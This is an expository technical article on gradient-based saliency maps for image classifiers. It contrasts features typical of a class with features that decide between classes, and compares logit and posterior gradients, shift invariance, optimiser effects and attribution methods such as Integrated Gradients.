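# Class membership and class typicality in gradient-based saliency methods

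## Typical features and deciding features

A saliency map scores each element of a neural network's input by its importance to one of the network's outputs. For an image classifier, it is usually a heat map over the photograph, bright at the pixels that matter to a particular class. Gradient-based methods derive the scores from the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel. Engineers and researchers use the maps to check what a network relies on, for instance whether it recognises a sled dog by the animal or by the snow behind it.

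A feature may be "important" because most members of the class have it, or because it shows that the input belongs to this class rather than another. Nearly every husky has fur, but having fur doesn't distinguish a husky from a cat, let alone from a malamute, a similar Arctic breed. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) finds no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and separates the pointwise question "Why Husky?" from the contrastive question "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". It notes that a map of fur texture may help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog rather than a cat.

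### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A neural classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, that takes an input x and returns one score for each class it knows. For an image, x is the list of pixel values. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the correct class tends to get the highest score. The raw score for class c is the logit, f_c(x), which can be any real number. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

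p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

where the sum runs over all classes k. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result p(c | x) is the posterior, the probability of the class given the input, as the classifier computes it.

An ordinary classifier outputs only the posterior, not the class-conditional density p(x | c), which measures how probable the input is among members of the class. A blurred, oddly cropped photograph may be very improbable as a picture of a husky and still get a husky posterior near one if it is even less probable as a picture of anything else.

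The gradient of the logit f_c for class c with respect to the input consists of one derivative, ∂f_c/∂x_i, for each pixel value x_i. Each derivative gives the rate at which the class score would change if that value changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. Saliency methods hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the image, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the weights. Computing the input gradient takes a single backward pass. The simplest gradient-based saliency map displays the size of the derivative at every pixel. Other methods aim at an attribution, which divides the output value, or a difference between two outputs, among the input features.

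### Typicality and diagnostic value

A feature is typical of a class if most members of the class have it, meaning that p(feature | class) is high. It can be typical even if other classes have it too. A feature's diagnostic value for a class is p(class | feature), the share of things with the feature that belong to the class.

The useful quantity for comparing two classes is the likelihood ratio, p(feature | target class) divided by p(feature | foil). The target class is the one whose prediction needs explaining, and the foil is the rival in the question "why this class rather than that one?". By Bayes' rule, observing the feature multiplies the odds of target against foil by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A deciding feature is therefore one whose change would shift the classifier's preference between the target class and the foil.

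The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference between typical and deciding features. Suppose that huskies, malamutes and tabby cats are equally common, that features occur independently within each class, and that a classifier computes the posterior exactly.

| Feature | p(feature \| husky) | p(feature \| malamute) | p(feature \| tabby) | p(husky \| feature) | Ratio, husky to malamute | Ratio, husky to tabby |
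|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog muzzle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1 | 45 |
| Blue eyes | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 20 | 8 |

Fur is the most typical husky feature, but it is just as common in the other two classes, so knowing that an animal has fur leaves the probability of husky unchanged at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95) = 1/3. The muzzle raises it to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.02) = 0.49. Blue eyes raise it the most, to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02 + 0.05) = 0.85, even though most huskies in the example lack them.

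The figure of 0.49 for the muzzle combines two very different likelihood ratios. A muzzle multiplies the odds of husky against tabby by 45 but leaves the odds of husky against malamute unchanged. Only the eyes distinguish the two dogs, but the muzzle distinguishes a husky from a tabby far better than the eyes do. Ranking the features by p(husky | feature) puts the eyes first, even when the question is why the animal is not a cat. That probability also depends on how common the classes are. If malamutes were ten times as common as each of the other two classes, p(husky | blue eyes) would drop from 0.85 to 0.62, while both likelihood ratios for blue eyes would stay the same.

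Changing one feature at a time also shows that typical features and deciding features can differ. An animal with all three features gets a posterior of 0.95 for husky. If its eyes are brown instead of blue, husky falls to 0.37, behind malamute at 0.61. If it has blue eyes but a cat's short face in place of the muzzle, tabby leads husky by 0.54 to 0.44. Removing only the fur leaves all three posteriors unchanged. Blue eyes can therefore decide the classification without being typical, while fur is typical but has no effect on it. The muzzle is typical of huskies but decides the classification only when the foil is the cat.

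Everyday questions can easily leave the foil unstated. Elisha and colleagues place "Why Husky?" among the questions with no alternative, but they would expect a class-level answer to include the distinctive fur pattern and the blue eyes, because these separate huskies from other dogs. Other dogs are therefore the foil, although the question does not mention them. (In the table, fur means the presence of a coat, not its pattern.)

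### Prototypes and cue validity

Psychologists studying how people categorize things drew related distinctions in the 1970s. Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips proposed a feature comparison model of memory for word meanings in 1974. As Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978) restate it in *Issues in Semantic Memory*, a concept's features lie on a scale from defining ones, which are essential to the concept, to merely characteristic ones. For birds, being animate and having feathers are defining, while a particular size and certain predatory relations to other animals are characteristic. To verify a sentence such as "A robin is a bird", people first compare all the features of both concepts. They quickly answer yes if the similarity is very high and no if it is very low, as between pencil and bird. Penguins and bats fall in between, so people make a slower check using only the defining features.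 On this account, people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a chicken is one because robins share more of the characteristic features of birds.

Characteristic features are similar to typical features. Defining features, however, belong to a concept regardless of the alternatives, whereas deciding features depend on them. For example, feathers distinguish a robin from a bat but not from a chicken.

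Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes, the clearest examples of a category, took rival categories into account. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of twenty members from each of six everyday categories, such as fruit, furniture and vehicles. They scored each member by how widely its attributes occurred among the other members, and the scores correlated strongly with earlier ratings of how good an example of the category it was. Four of the six categories had only one attribute common to all twenty members, and the other two had none. Three of those four attributes were also true of many things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" holds for every fruit but also for bread, just as huskies have fur but so do many other animals.

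Rosch and Mervis also found that the better examples of a category shared fewer attributes with contrasting categories, so a prototype in their sense is distinctive as well as typical. They connected the two findings through cue validity, a measure from earlier research. Cue validity is the frequency of a cue in one category divided by its total frequency over all the relevant categories, which is p(class | feature). For natural categories of concrete objects, they expected wide sharing of attributes within a category to go together with little overlap with contrasting categories, because people tend to form categories where attributes cluster.

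That expectation is weaker for narrow categories. Rosch observed in *Principles of Categorization* that objects at the level of "chair" or "car" share many attributes with each other and few with objects in rival categories. A kitchen chair, however, shares most of its attributes with other kinds of chair, so cue validity is lower at that level. The same is true of the invented animals. If huskies and malamutes form a single class, "dog", the muzzle is both typical of the class, at 0.90, and almost conclusive, with p(dog | muzzle) = 0.99. If the two breeds are separate classes, the muzzle is just as typical as before, but p(husky | muzzle) is only 0.49. A classifier that has to tell breeds apart works at this narrow level, where a feature's typicality is a poor guide to whether it decides the class.

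Typicality can be graded even when membership is not, although some readers of the prototype research concluded that membership itself is a matter of degree. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's tasks with sharply defined categories, such as odd number, even number and plane geometry figure. People still rated some members as better examples than others and verified the better ones faster. In the last experiment, new participants were first asked whether membership in each category comes in degrees. They judged "odd number" to be well defined, but still gave its members graded ratings. Whether a number is odd depends only on its remainder when divided by two, even if some odd numbers seem to be better examples than others.

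Researchers later applied these ideas to neural networks. In *Global Semantic Description of Objects based on Prototype Theory*, Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2019) built a prototype for each image category from the average and spread of network features over its typical members, together with a weight for each feature's relevance. Their motivating example was the dalmatian, which people describe as a dog and then distinguish, implicitly from other dogs, by its spotted coat.

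*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives a measure of typicality for networks with several layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. Such a network learns to predict an item's properties, and it learns them as separate distinctions, such as animal against plant or bird against fish. Each distinction is an axis, and an item's typicality is its position along that axis, so the most typical birds lie farthest from the fish. Each property also has a weight on every axis. In a small data set of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, "can move" has a positive weight on the axis from plant to animal, but the formula gives it a weight of zero on the bird–fish axis because the canary and the salmon both move. These networks predict properties from items, the reverse of what a classifier does, so the result bears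 on saliency maps only by analogy. Still, the natural definition of typicality in these networks already includes a foil, a class that the item is contrasted with.

### Fact and foil in philosophy

Philosophers of explanation came to the idea of a foil differently, by studying causes. Around 1990 they were debating questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", in which P is the fact and Q the foil. Lipton's *Making a Difference* begins with a famine in India. A peasant may attribute it to the drought, and a World Health Organization official to the government's failure to stock food. Both are real causes. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

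Lipton argues that the foil matters even when P and Q exclude each other, as the labels of a softmax classifier do. If explaining P were enough to explain the absence of Q, then whatever explained P against one incompatible foil would explain it against all of them. High altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race, if only Johnson runs well in thin air, but it does not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won if Williams is an altitude specialist too. Similarly, the dog muzzle explains "husky rather than tabby" but not "husky rather than malamute". A single unlabelled map for "husky" does not show which bright region bears on which rival class.

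Lipton's own account requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Paresis can follow untreated syphilis, so syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, provided that Jones did not have syphilis too. Lipton leaves open what to do when the fact and the foil differ in several ways. If the features are independent within each class, we can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios. The muzzle and the blue eyes together multiply the odds of husky against tabby by 45 × 8 = 360.

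The position of the contrast also matters. Khalifa points out that why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry calls for a very different answer from why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. A saliency map usually contrasts two labels for the same image, not two images with the same label, so there is no second animal to inspect. Lipton's account is easy to apply only when there are two actual cases. He argues that the ideal comparison would be between the instance and the same instance as it would have been without the effect. With a classifier, one can make that comparison by altering the image until the predicted class changes, which produces a counterfactual input. But a difficulty Lipton raises still applies, because there is usually no single answer to what would have been different beforehand had the outcome been different. In the example, the classifier would call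 the animal a tabby if it lost its muzzle, and also if it lost both its muzzle and its blue eyes.

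## What the gradient of a class score means in a softmax classifier

A softmax classifier gives each class two scores, the logit and the posterior, and a saliency map can use the gradient of either. The two gradients can rank the same features in opposite orders.

### Two early choices

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines the explanation vector for an input as the gradient of the posterior probability that the input does not belong to the class the classifier chose. A positive entry means that increasing the feature would make the chosen class less likely. For two-class problems, the paper uses the gradient of the probability of the positive class instead.

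These vectors are contrastive, because one class can lose probability only if others gain it. In one test, Baehrens and colleagues compared *Iris versicolor* with two other species, using petal and sepal measurements from 150 irises. Petal size mattered most in both comparisons, but in opposite directions, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. In another test, on handwritten twos and eights, the vector for a two marked the missing strokes that would have made it an eight, so a stroke can be a deciding feature of an image that lacks it.

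In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the logit as the class score and mapped the size of its derivative with respect to each pixel. For images close to a given photograph, the logit is approximately a linear function of the pixels, and each derivative is a pixel's weight.

Their reason for preferring the logit came from a second technique in the same paper, which generates an image of a class. It starts from a blank image and changes the pixels step by step to maximise

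f_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

where the second term keeps the pixel values small. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that a posterior can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. They wanted the image to depend on the target class alone, so they maximised its logit. They also tried the posterior, but the results were not visually prominent. Their conclusion nevertheless describes the saliency maps as showing areas "discriminative with respect to the given class", although they had chosen the score to keep other classes out.

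Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, started from the posterior and worked out what to add to it. Maximising log p(c | x) with the same penalty on pixel values gives mostly grey images with a few edges in strategic places. They replaced the penalty with log p(x), the log probability of the image under a separate model of the data. By Bayes' rule,

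log p(c | x) + log p(x) = log p(x | c) + log p(c)

The last term does not depend on the image, so the maximum is the most probable input within the class, which is the most typical one. Montavon and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. Their network classified every generated digit with full certainty, but the digits looked sharp and realistic only when the method included a model of the data or a network that generates images. A network can therefore classify an input with full certainty even when the input is not typical of its class.

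### The logits of the example

The invented huskies, malamutes and tabby cats show how much the two can differ. The simplest way to write their classifier is to set each logit to the log of the class-conditional density, f_c(x) = log p(x | c). The three classes are equally common, so softmax then gives the exact posterior. The features are independent within each class, so each logit is a constant plus a weight for every feature present. The weight is log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of the class that has the feature. If x_i is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, the derivative of the logit with respect to x_i is that feature's weight.

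| Feature | Husky logit | Malamute logit | Tabby logit | Husky minus malamute | Husky minus tabby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog muzzle | 2.20 | 2.20 | −3.89 | 0 | 6.09 |
| Blue eyes | −0.41 | −3.89 | −2.94 | 3.49 | 2.54 |

The husky logit ranks the features by how typical they are of huskies. Fur comes first, and blue eyes get a negative weight because only 40% of huskies have them. The features that decide between two classes appear in the last two columns, where one logit is subtracted from another using unrounded weights.

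In the example, the equivalent of Simonyan's class image is the animal with the highest husky logit. It has fur and a muzzle, but its eyes are not blue. This is the most common kind of husky, at 51% of the breed, but the classifier labels it a malamute. Maximising the posterior instead produces an animal with a muzzle and blue eyes, with or without fur.

### Shift invariance

The logits in the table are only one of infinitely many sets that describe the same classifier. Suppose we add the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit. Softmax then gives

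exp(f_c(x) + g(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x) + g(x)) = exp(g(x)) exp(f_c(x)) / [exp(g(x)) Σ_k exp(f_k(x))] = p(c | x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves every posterior unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels in the softmax. This property, called shift invariance, holds no matter how g depends on the input. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g.

In the example, subtracting the malamute logit from all three logits gives the husky logit weights of 0, 0 and 3.49. Subtracting the tabby logit instead gives it weights of 0, 6.09 and 2.54. Adding 10 to every logit whenever fur is present raises the husky weight for fur from 2.94 to 12.94. All these versions of the classifier give every animal the same posteriors, but saliency maps of their husky logits would highlight different features.

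Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, drew the general conclusion that one can give a logit gradient any structure, without changing any prediction, by choosing the function g added to every logit. They called individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own" and noted that much of the work on saliency maps had relied on them.

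This freedom has a precise limit. Taking the log of the softmax formula gives log p(c | x) = f_c(x) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)), and the last term is the same for all classes. Two sets of logits with equal posteriors can therefore differ only by a common shift. The difference between two logits is

f_t(x) − f_j(x) = log [p(t | x) / p(j | x)]

which is the log odds of the target class t against the rival j. The posteriors determine this difference and its gradient completely, whereas they leave the gradient of a single logit open.

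In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then applied Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activations and gradients into a coarse heat map. The maps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the maps based on posteriors did not change. Further training would not correct the network, because the loss depends only on the posteriors and so its derivative with respect to the shift is zero.

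Posterior gradients can also be unreliable. Although two classifiers with identical posteriors have identical posterior gradients, the gradients may not be similar when the posteriors are only nearly identical. Srinivas and Fleuret considered adding a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. The ripple changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change each derivative by as much as mε, which grows without limit as m increases.

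Both constructions prove only what is possible. An ordinary network has no corner detector deliberately added to its logits, so the meaning of its logit gradients depends on the shift that training happens to produce.

### Logits as log densities

In one interpretation, the shift carries information about how probable the input is. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, defined a joint density of inputs and classes from the logits of any classifier:

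p(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total over all inputs and classes equal to one. Summing over the classes gives the density of the input alone, p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z. Dividing the joint density of input and class by p(x) recovers the softmax formula, so the definition is consistent with the classifier's posteriors. Every softmax classifier therefore implies a density over images, even if nobody trained it to model images.

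For a given class, log p(x | c) equals f_c(x) minus log Z and log p(c), neither of which depends on the input. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input, we get

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ f_c(x)

as Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out. On this reading, the logit gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class. The logits in the table have this meaning by construction. Simonyan's class images become the most probable inputs under the implied density, apart from the penalty on pixel values.

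The equation always holds for the implied density, but it describes real huskies only if that density matches the density of real photographs. The posteriors cannot guarantee a match because softmax is shift-invariant. Adding g(x) to every logit multiplies the implied density of each image by exp(g(x)), up to a constant, and leaves all the posteriors unchanged. A perfect classifier could therefore imply almost any density of images.

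Grathwohl and colleagues used this freedom to fit the density to the data. They added log p(x), which ordinary training does not include, to the training objective. This required drawing sample images from the model throughout training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of similar design, and could also generate images of each class.

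Srinivas and Fleuret tested how well the density implied by an ordinary classifier matches the data. Nobody can compute Z for a large network, but it cancels in the ratio between the densities of an image and a noisy copy of it, which equals the exponential of the difference between their logits. They trained an 18-layer network to 78% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The network assigned higher densities to noisy images than to the real ones, so an accurate classifier can imply a density that is clearly wrong. They still suspected that a partial match explains why logit gradients often resemble objects, and they tested this by strengthening and weakening the match during training.

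The implied density also splits the logit gradient into two parts:

∇ f_t(x) = ∇ log p(t | x) + ∇ log p(x)

The first part of the logit gradient depends on how the target class compares with its rivals. The second is the same for every class, and adding the same function of the input to every logit can change it arbitrarily. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) plotted the logit gradient and both of its parts for a 50-layer network trained to resist misleading changes to images. They marked the 10% of pixels with the largest values. From a few visual examples, they suggested that the network picked up shapes, which they consider closer to a model of the images than textures are.

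### The gradient of the posterior

The first part follows directly from the softmax formula. Differentiating log p(t | x) = f_t(x) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) gives

∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ f_t(x) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ f_j(x)

The posteriors sum to one, so we can also write the right-hand side as a sum over the rivals:

∇ log p(t | x) = Σ_{j≠t} p(j | x) [∇ f_t(x) − ∇ f_j(x)]

Every term is the difference between two logit gradients, so any shift common to all the logits cancels. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) describe this result in *ECSEL* for their classifier, which has an explicit formula for each class. A feature raises the probability of a class only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the scores. A feature that raises every score equally, like fur in the example, has no effect on the posterior.

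The gradient of the posterior is p(t | x) times the gradient of its log. For a single image, this factor is the same for every pixel, so the two maps differ only in overall brightness. This explains why *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) reports almost no difference between the two in Grad-CAM maps. It does report a difference with a variant that sums gradients over a series of images from a baseline to the input, because p(t | x) changes along that series.

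*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for Grad-CAM heat maps, before the step that discards negative values. The map for the posterior is a probability-weighted sum of the differences between the target's logit map and each rival's. If the target's logit map highlights a region that belongs to another class, subtracting that class's map can remove it. The region is fully removed only if that class holds most of the remaining probability, because the differences from other rivals may keep it bright.

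For the animal with all three features, the posteriors are 0.950 for husky, 0.047 for malamute and 0.003 for tabby. The gradient of log p(husky | x) is then:

- fur: 0
- dog muzzle: 0.0026 × 6.09 = 0.016
- blue eyes: 0.0475 × 3.49 + 0.0026 × 2.54 = 0.172

Blue eyes, which ranked last in the logit gradient, now rank first. They have about eleven times the weight of the muzzle, because the malamute is 18 times as probable as the tabby and the muzzle doesn't distinguish the two dogs. The gradient thus gives the most weight to the contrast with whichever rival is currently most probable, even if the user wanted a comparison with the cat.

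All three values are also small. The probabilities of the rivals add up to 1 − p(t | x), so the gradient shrinks as p(t | x) approaches 1, an effect called saturation. If the target's logit is 10 higher than that of its only rival, the difference between their gradients is multiplied by only 0.000045. A uniform reduction does not affect a map that is rescaled for display, and dividing the sum by 1 − p(t | x) turns it into a weighted average of the contrasts. But Srinivas and Fleuret warned that when the gradient is close to zero, noise from training can easily dominate it.

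Baehrens and colleagues had already described the extreme case, in which the probability of the class can reach its maximum at the centre of a cluster of examples, making the explanation vector zero. They proposed using second derivatives there. These show which feature matters, but not whether to increase or decrease it, and they don't help where the probability is completely flat.

Saturation can also hide a feature's total contribution. Replacing the animal's muzzle with a cat's face lowers the husky posterior almost as far as changing its eyes to brown, yet the derivative for the muzzle is only about a tenth of the one for the eyes. This is because the gradient describes small changes around the present input, where the tabby posterior is almost zero. After the muzzle is replaced, tabby becomes the leading rival class and the derivative for the muzzle rises from 0.016 to 3.28.

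Lerma and Lucas generally favoured posteriors, because classifiers are trained on them and adding the same term to every logit leaves them unchanged. They made an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that use the gradient at a single input. They thought logits might work better there, because the gradient of a posterior shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. The gradient of the difference between two logits is unaffected by either problem, but the user has to choose which class to compare against.

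### The average class

The loss places no constraint on the common shift, but the training procedure does. In most classifiers, the last layer computes each logit as f_c(x) = w_c · h(x) + b_c. Here h(x) is the list of activations in the layer before, w_c is the class's weight vector and b_c is a constant. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the log of the posterior of the correct class. For one training example, its gradient with respect to the class weights is

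∂loss/∂w_c = (p(c | x) − y_c) h(x)

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the posteriors and the y_c sum to one over the classes, so these gradients sum to zero.

A step of plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the class weight vectors exactly where it was. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also shrinks the sum. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the sum after n steps is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ times its initial value. The same holds for the constants b_c if the decay applies to them too. Once both sums are close to zero, the K logits average to about zero for every input, and

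f_t(x) ≈ f_t(x) − (1/K) Σ_k f_k(x) = (1/K) Σ_j [f_t(x) − f_j(x)]

Each logit is then roughly a comparison between its class and the average class, and so is its gradient. Simonyan's hope of isolating one class by using its logit would fail in such a network, because the logit already depends on the other classes.

Earlier work supports the main steps of this argument. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) traced the zero sum to the shift invariance of softmax. They proved that under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the sum of the weights stays constant without weight decay and decays exponentially with it. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) derived the same zero sum for language models, whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). They showed that ordinary gradient descent keeps the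 average weight vector at its initial value, even with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

The initial value matters because the decay can be slow. In one run, Kunin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001. At those settings, without momentum, the sum takes about 69,000 steps to halve. With many classes, however, the average weight vector starts out small relative to a typical one. If the weights start as independent random numbers centred on zero, the average is about 3% as long as a typical weight vector with 1,000 classes, and about 58% as long with three.

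In the example, subtracting the average logit gives the husky logit weights of 0 for fur (the most typical feature), 2.03 for the muzzle and 2.01 for blue eyes. The muzzle and eye weights are almost equal, which hides how differently the two features distinguish a husky from each of the two rival classes.

This result limits the density interpretation. If the logits average to zero, the sum of their exponentials is smallest when they are all equal, which means the classifier gives every class the same probability. The implied density is then lowest for the most ambiguous images and increases as the logits spread apart. It reflects how strongly the classifier favors some classes over others, and nothing in the argument ties it to how common an image is.

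Subtracting the average logit also makes a different comparison from the posterior gradient, because it weights all classes equally rather than by probability. Suppose the example had eight cat breeds, all with the tabby's feature frequencies, for ten classes in total. Subtracting the average logit would then give the muzzle a weight of 4.87 and the eyes 2.38. For an animal with all three features, the gradient of the log posterior would still give the eyes more weight, at 0.22 against 0.13 for the muzzle, because the malamute would remain the most probable alternative. In a data set with hundreds of unrelated classes, a logit map may therefore mostly show what separates dogs from everything else, even when the difficult choice is between two dog breeds.

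The argument fails for Adam, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk describe as the most widely used optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Rare tokens have smaller gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps, and the steps for all tokens no longer add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained language models with 125 to 760 million weights and divided the length of the average output vector by the average length of the vectors. This ratio was between 0.63 and 0.82 with standard Adam, but only 0.01 to 0.03 with a modified version that divides the steps of all tokens by a common measure.

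*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) also attributes the shared drift in the output vectors to Adam. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) extends this finding to the logits, whose average can drift along with the vectors. A single logit gradient in a language model can therefore contain a large component that has no effect on the choice of token. The effect should be smaller for image data sets with equally common classes, since those classes receive gradients of more similar size, but Adam does not guarantee a zero sum there either.

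The average logit of an image classifier can also differ from zero. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's logits, then added a constant to all the logits. For a 152-layer classifier trained to resist misleading changes, the constant mainly altered the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. They also brightened and darkened the original photographs and found that the average logit changed systematically. Softmax cancels such changes, so recording brightness in the average logit does not itself reduce the loss. For a standard classifier of the same design, the effect on contrast was much weaker, and shifts of only about 0.1 could destroy the content of the reconstruction. This may be because its average logit hardly varies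 between ordinary photographs, but the experiment did not measure that variation directly.

Subtracting the average logit before taking the gradient avoids relying on the optimiser and gives an exact comparison with the average class for any softmax classifier, however it was trained.

### Classifiers with a single output

A classifier with two classes often has only one score, s(x), and converts it into the probability of the positive class with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Solving for the score gives s = log(p / (1 − p)), the log odds of the positive class against the negative one. By Bayes' rule, its gradient is

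∇ s(x) = ∇ log p(x | positive) − ∇ log p(x | negative)

In a single-output classifier, the score is already a contrast between the positive class and the negative class, so adding something to it changes the prediction. Such a classifier for husky against malamute would have weights of 0, 0 and 3.49, the same as the difference column in the table.

A softmax classifier with two logits can represent the same posteriors, with s as the difference between the two logits. If the weights and the constants each sum to zero across the two classes, one logit is s/2 and the other is −s/2. But Lumadjeng and colleagues, whose method allows both designs, note that they train differently and can end up making different predictions.

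Baehrens and colleagues tested the two-class case on a problem where chemists already knew many of the deciding features. They trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed the gradient of the predicted probability for 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones. The one exception occurred in very few of the compounds.

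The gradients also varied between groups of compounds. Epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, raised the predicted probability in almost all compounds that contained them, but in steroids the gradient was just below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic.

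## What attribution methods compute and how far it depends on the class

The gradient of a class score gives the effect of a small change to each pixel on that score. Most common saliency methods multiply the gradient by something else, average it over several inputs, or change the rule for backpropagating it. These changes affect whether a map describes the slope of the score or divides up the score itself. Some of them also produce maps that stay nearly the same when the user selects a different class.

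### Sensitivity and decomposition

Montavon and colleagues separate two ways of explaining an output f(x). Sensitivity analysis gives input x_i the relevance

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by the squared partial derivative of the model's output f with respect to that pixel. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they divide up the local variation of f and not its value. For a car detector, they address the question "what makes this image more/less a car?". A decomposition divides the value f(x) itself among the pixels, which addresses "what makes this image a car?".

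Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and decomposition with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Sensitivity is high at the flower pixels because changing them could reveal more of the bird and raise the rooster score, although flowers are not evidence of a rooster. A decomposition should instead credit pixels that support the prediction, such as the red comb and wattle.

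The simplest decomposition is gradient times input:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Montavon and colleagues derive the products x_i · ∂f/∂x_i by approximating f with a linear function around a root point, an input where f is zero. The approximation generally leaves a remainder, but the remainder disappears in a network that has no additive constants and whose only nonlinear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and one can choose a root point close to zero on the same linear piece as the image. The products then add up exactly to f(x).

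*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the terms local and global attribution for much the same distinction. Its example is a linear model of a person's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The local attributions are the coefficients, 1.05 and 10. If the person puts 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the global attributions are the coefficients multiplied by those amounts, 105,000 and 10,000, so the first investment now ranks higher.

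The distinction between sensitivity and decomposition is separate from the one between typical and deciding features. In the invented example of huskies, malamutes and tabby cats, an animal with all three features has x_i = 1 for each, so gradient times input for the husky logit equals the feature weights. Sensitivity and decomposition therefore both rank fur first. For the husky logit minus the malamute logit, both give all the relevance to the eyes. The choice of output determines whether the map shows typical or deciding features.

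Sensitivity and decomposition give different results for absent features. If the animal loses its fur, the gradient for fur is still 2.94, but gradient times input is zero. This can hide a deciding feature. The classifier scores malamute above husky for the brown-eyed animal because its eyes are not blue. But gradient times input on the malamute logit minus the husky logit gives zero to all three features, because fur and muzzle have no weight in the difference and the input for blue eyes is zero. The whole difference comes from the constant term, which gradient times input leaves out.

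### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input attributes none of the rise to x.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

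IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For images, the baseline is usually a black image. In the flat example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually approximate the integral to within 5%.

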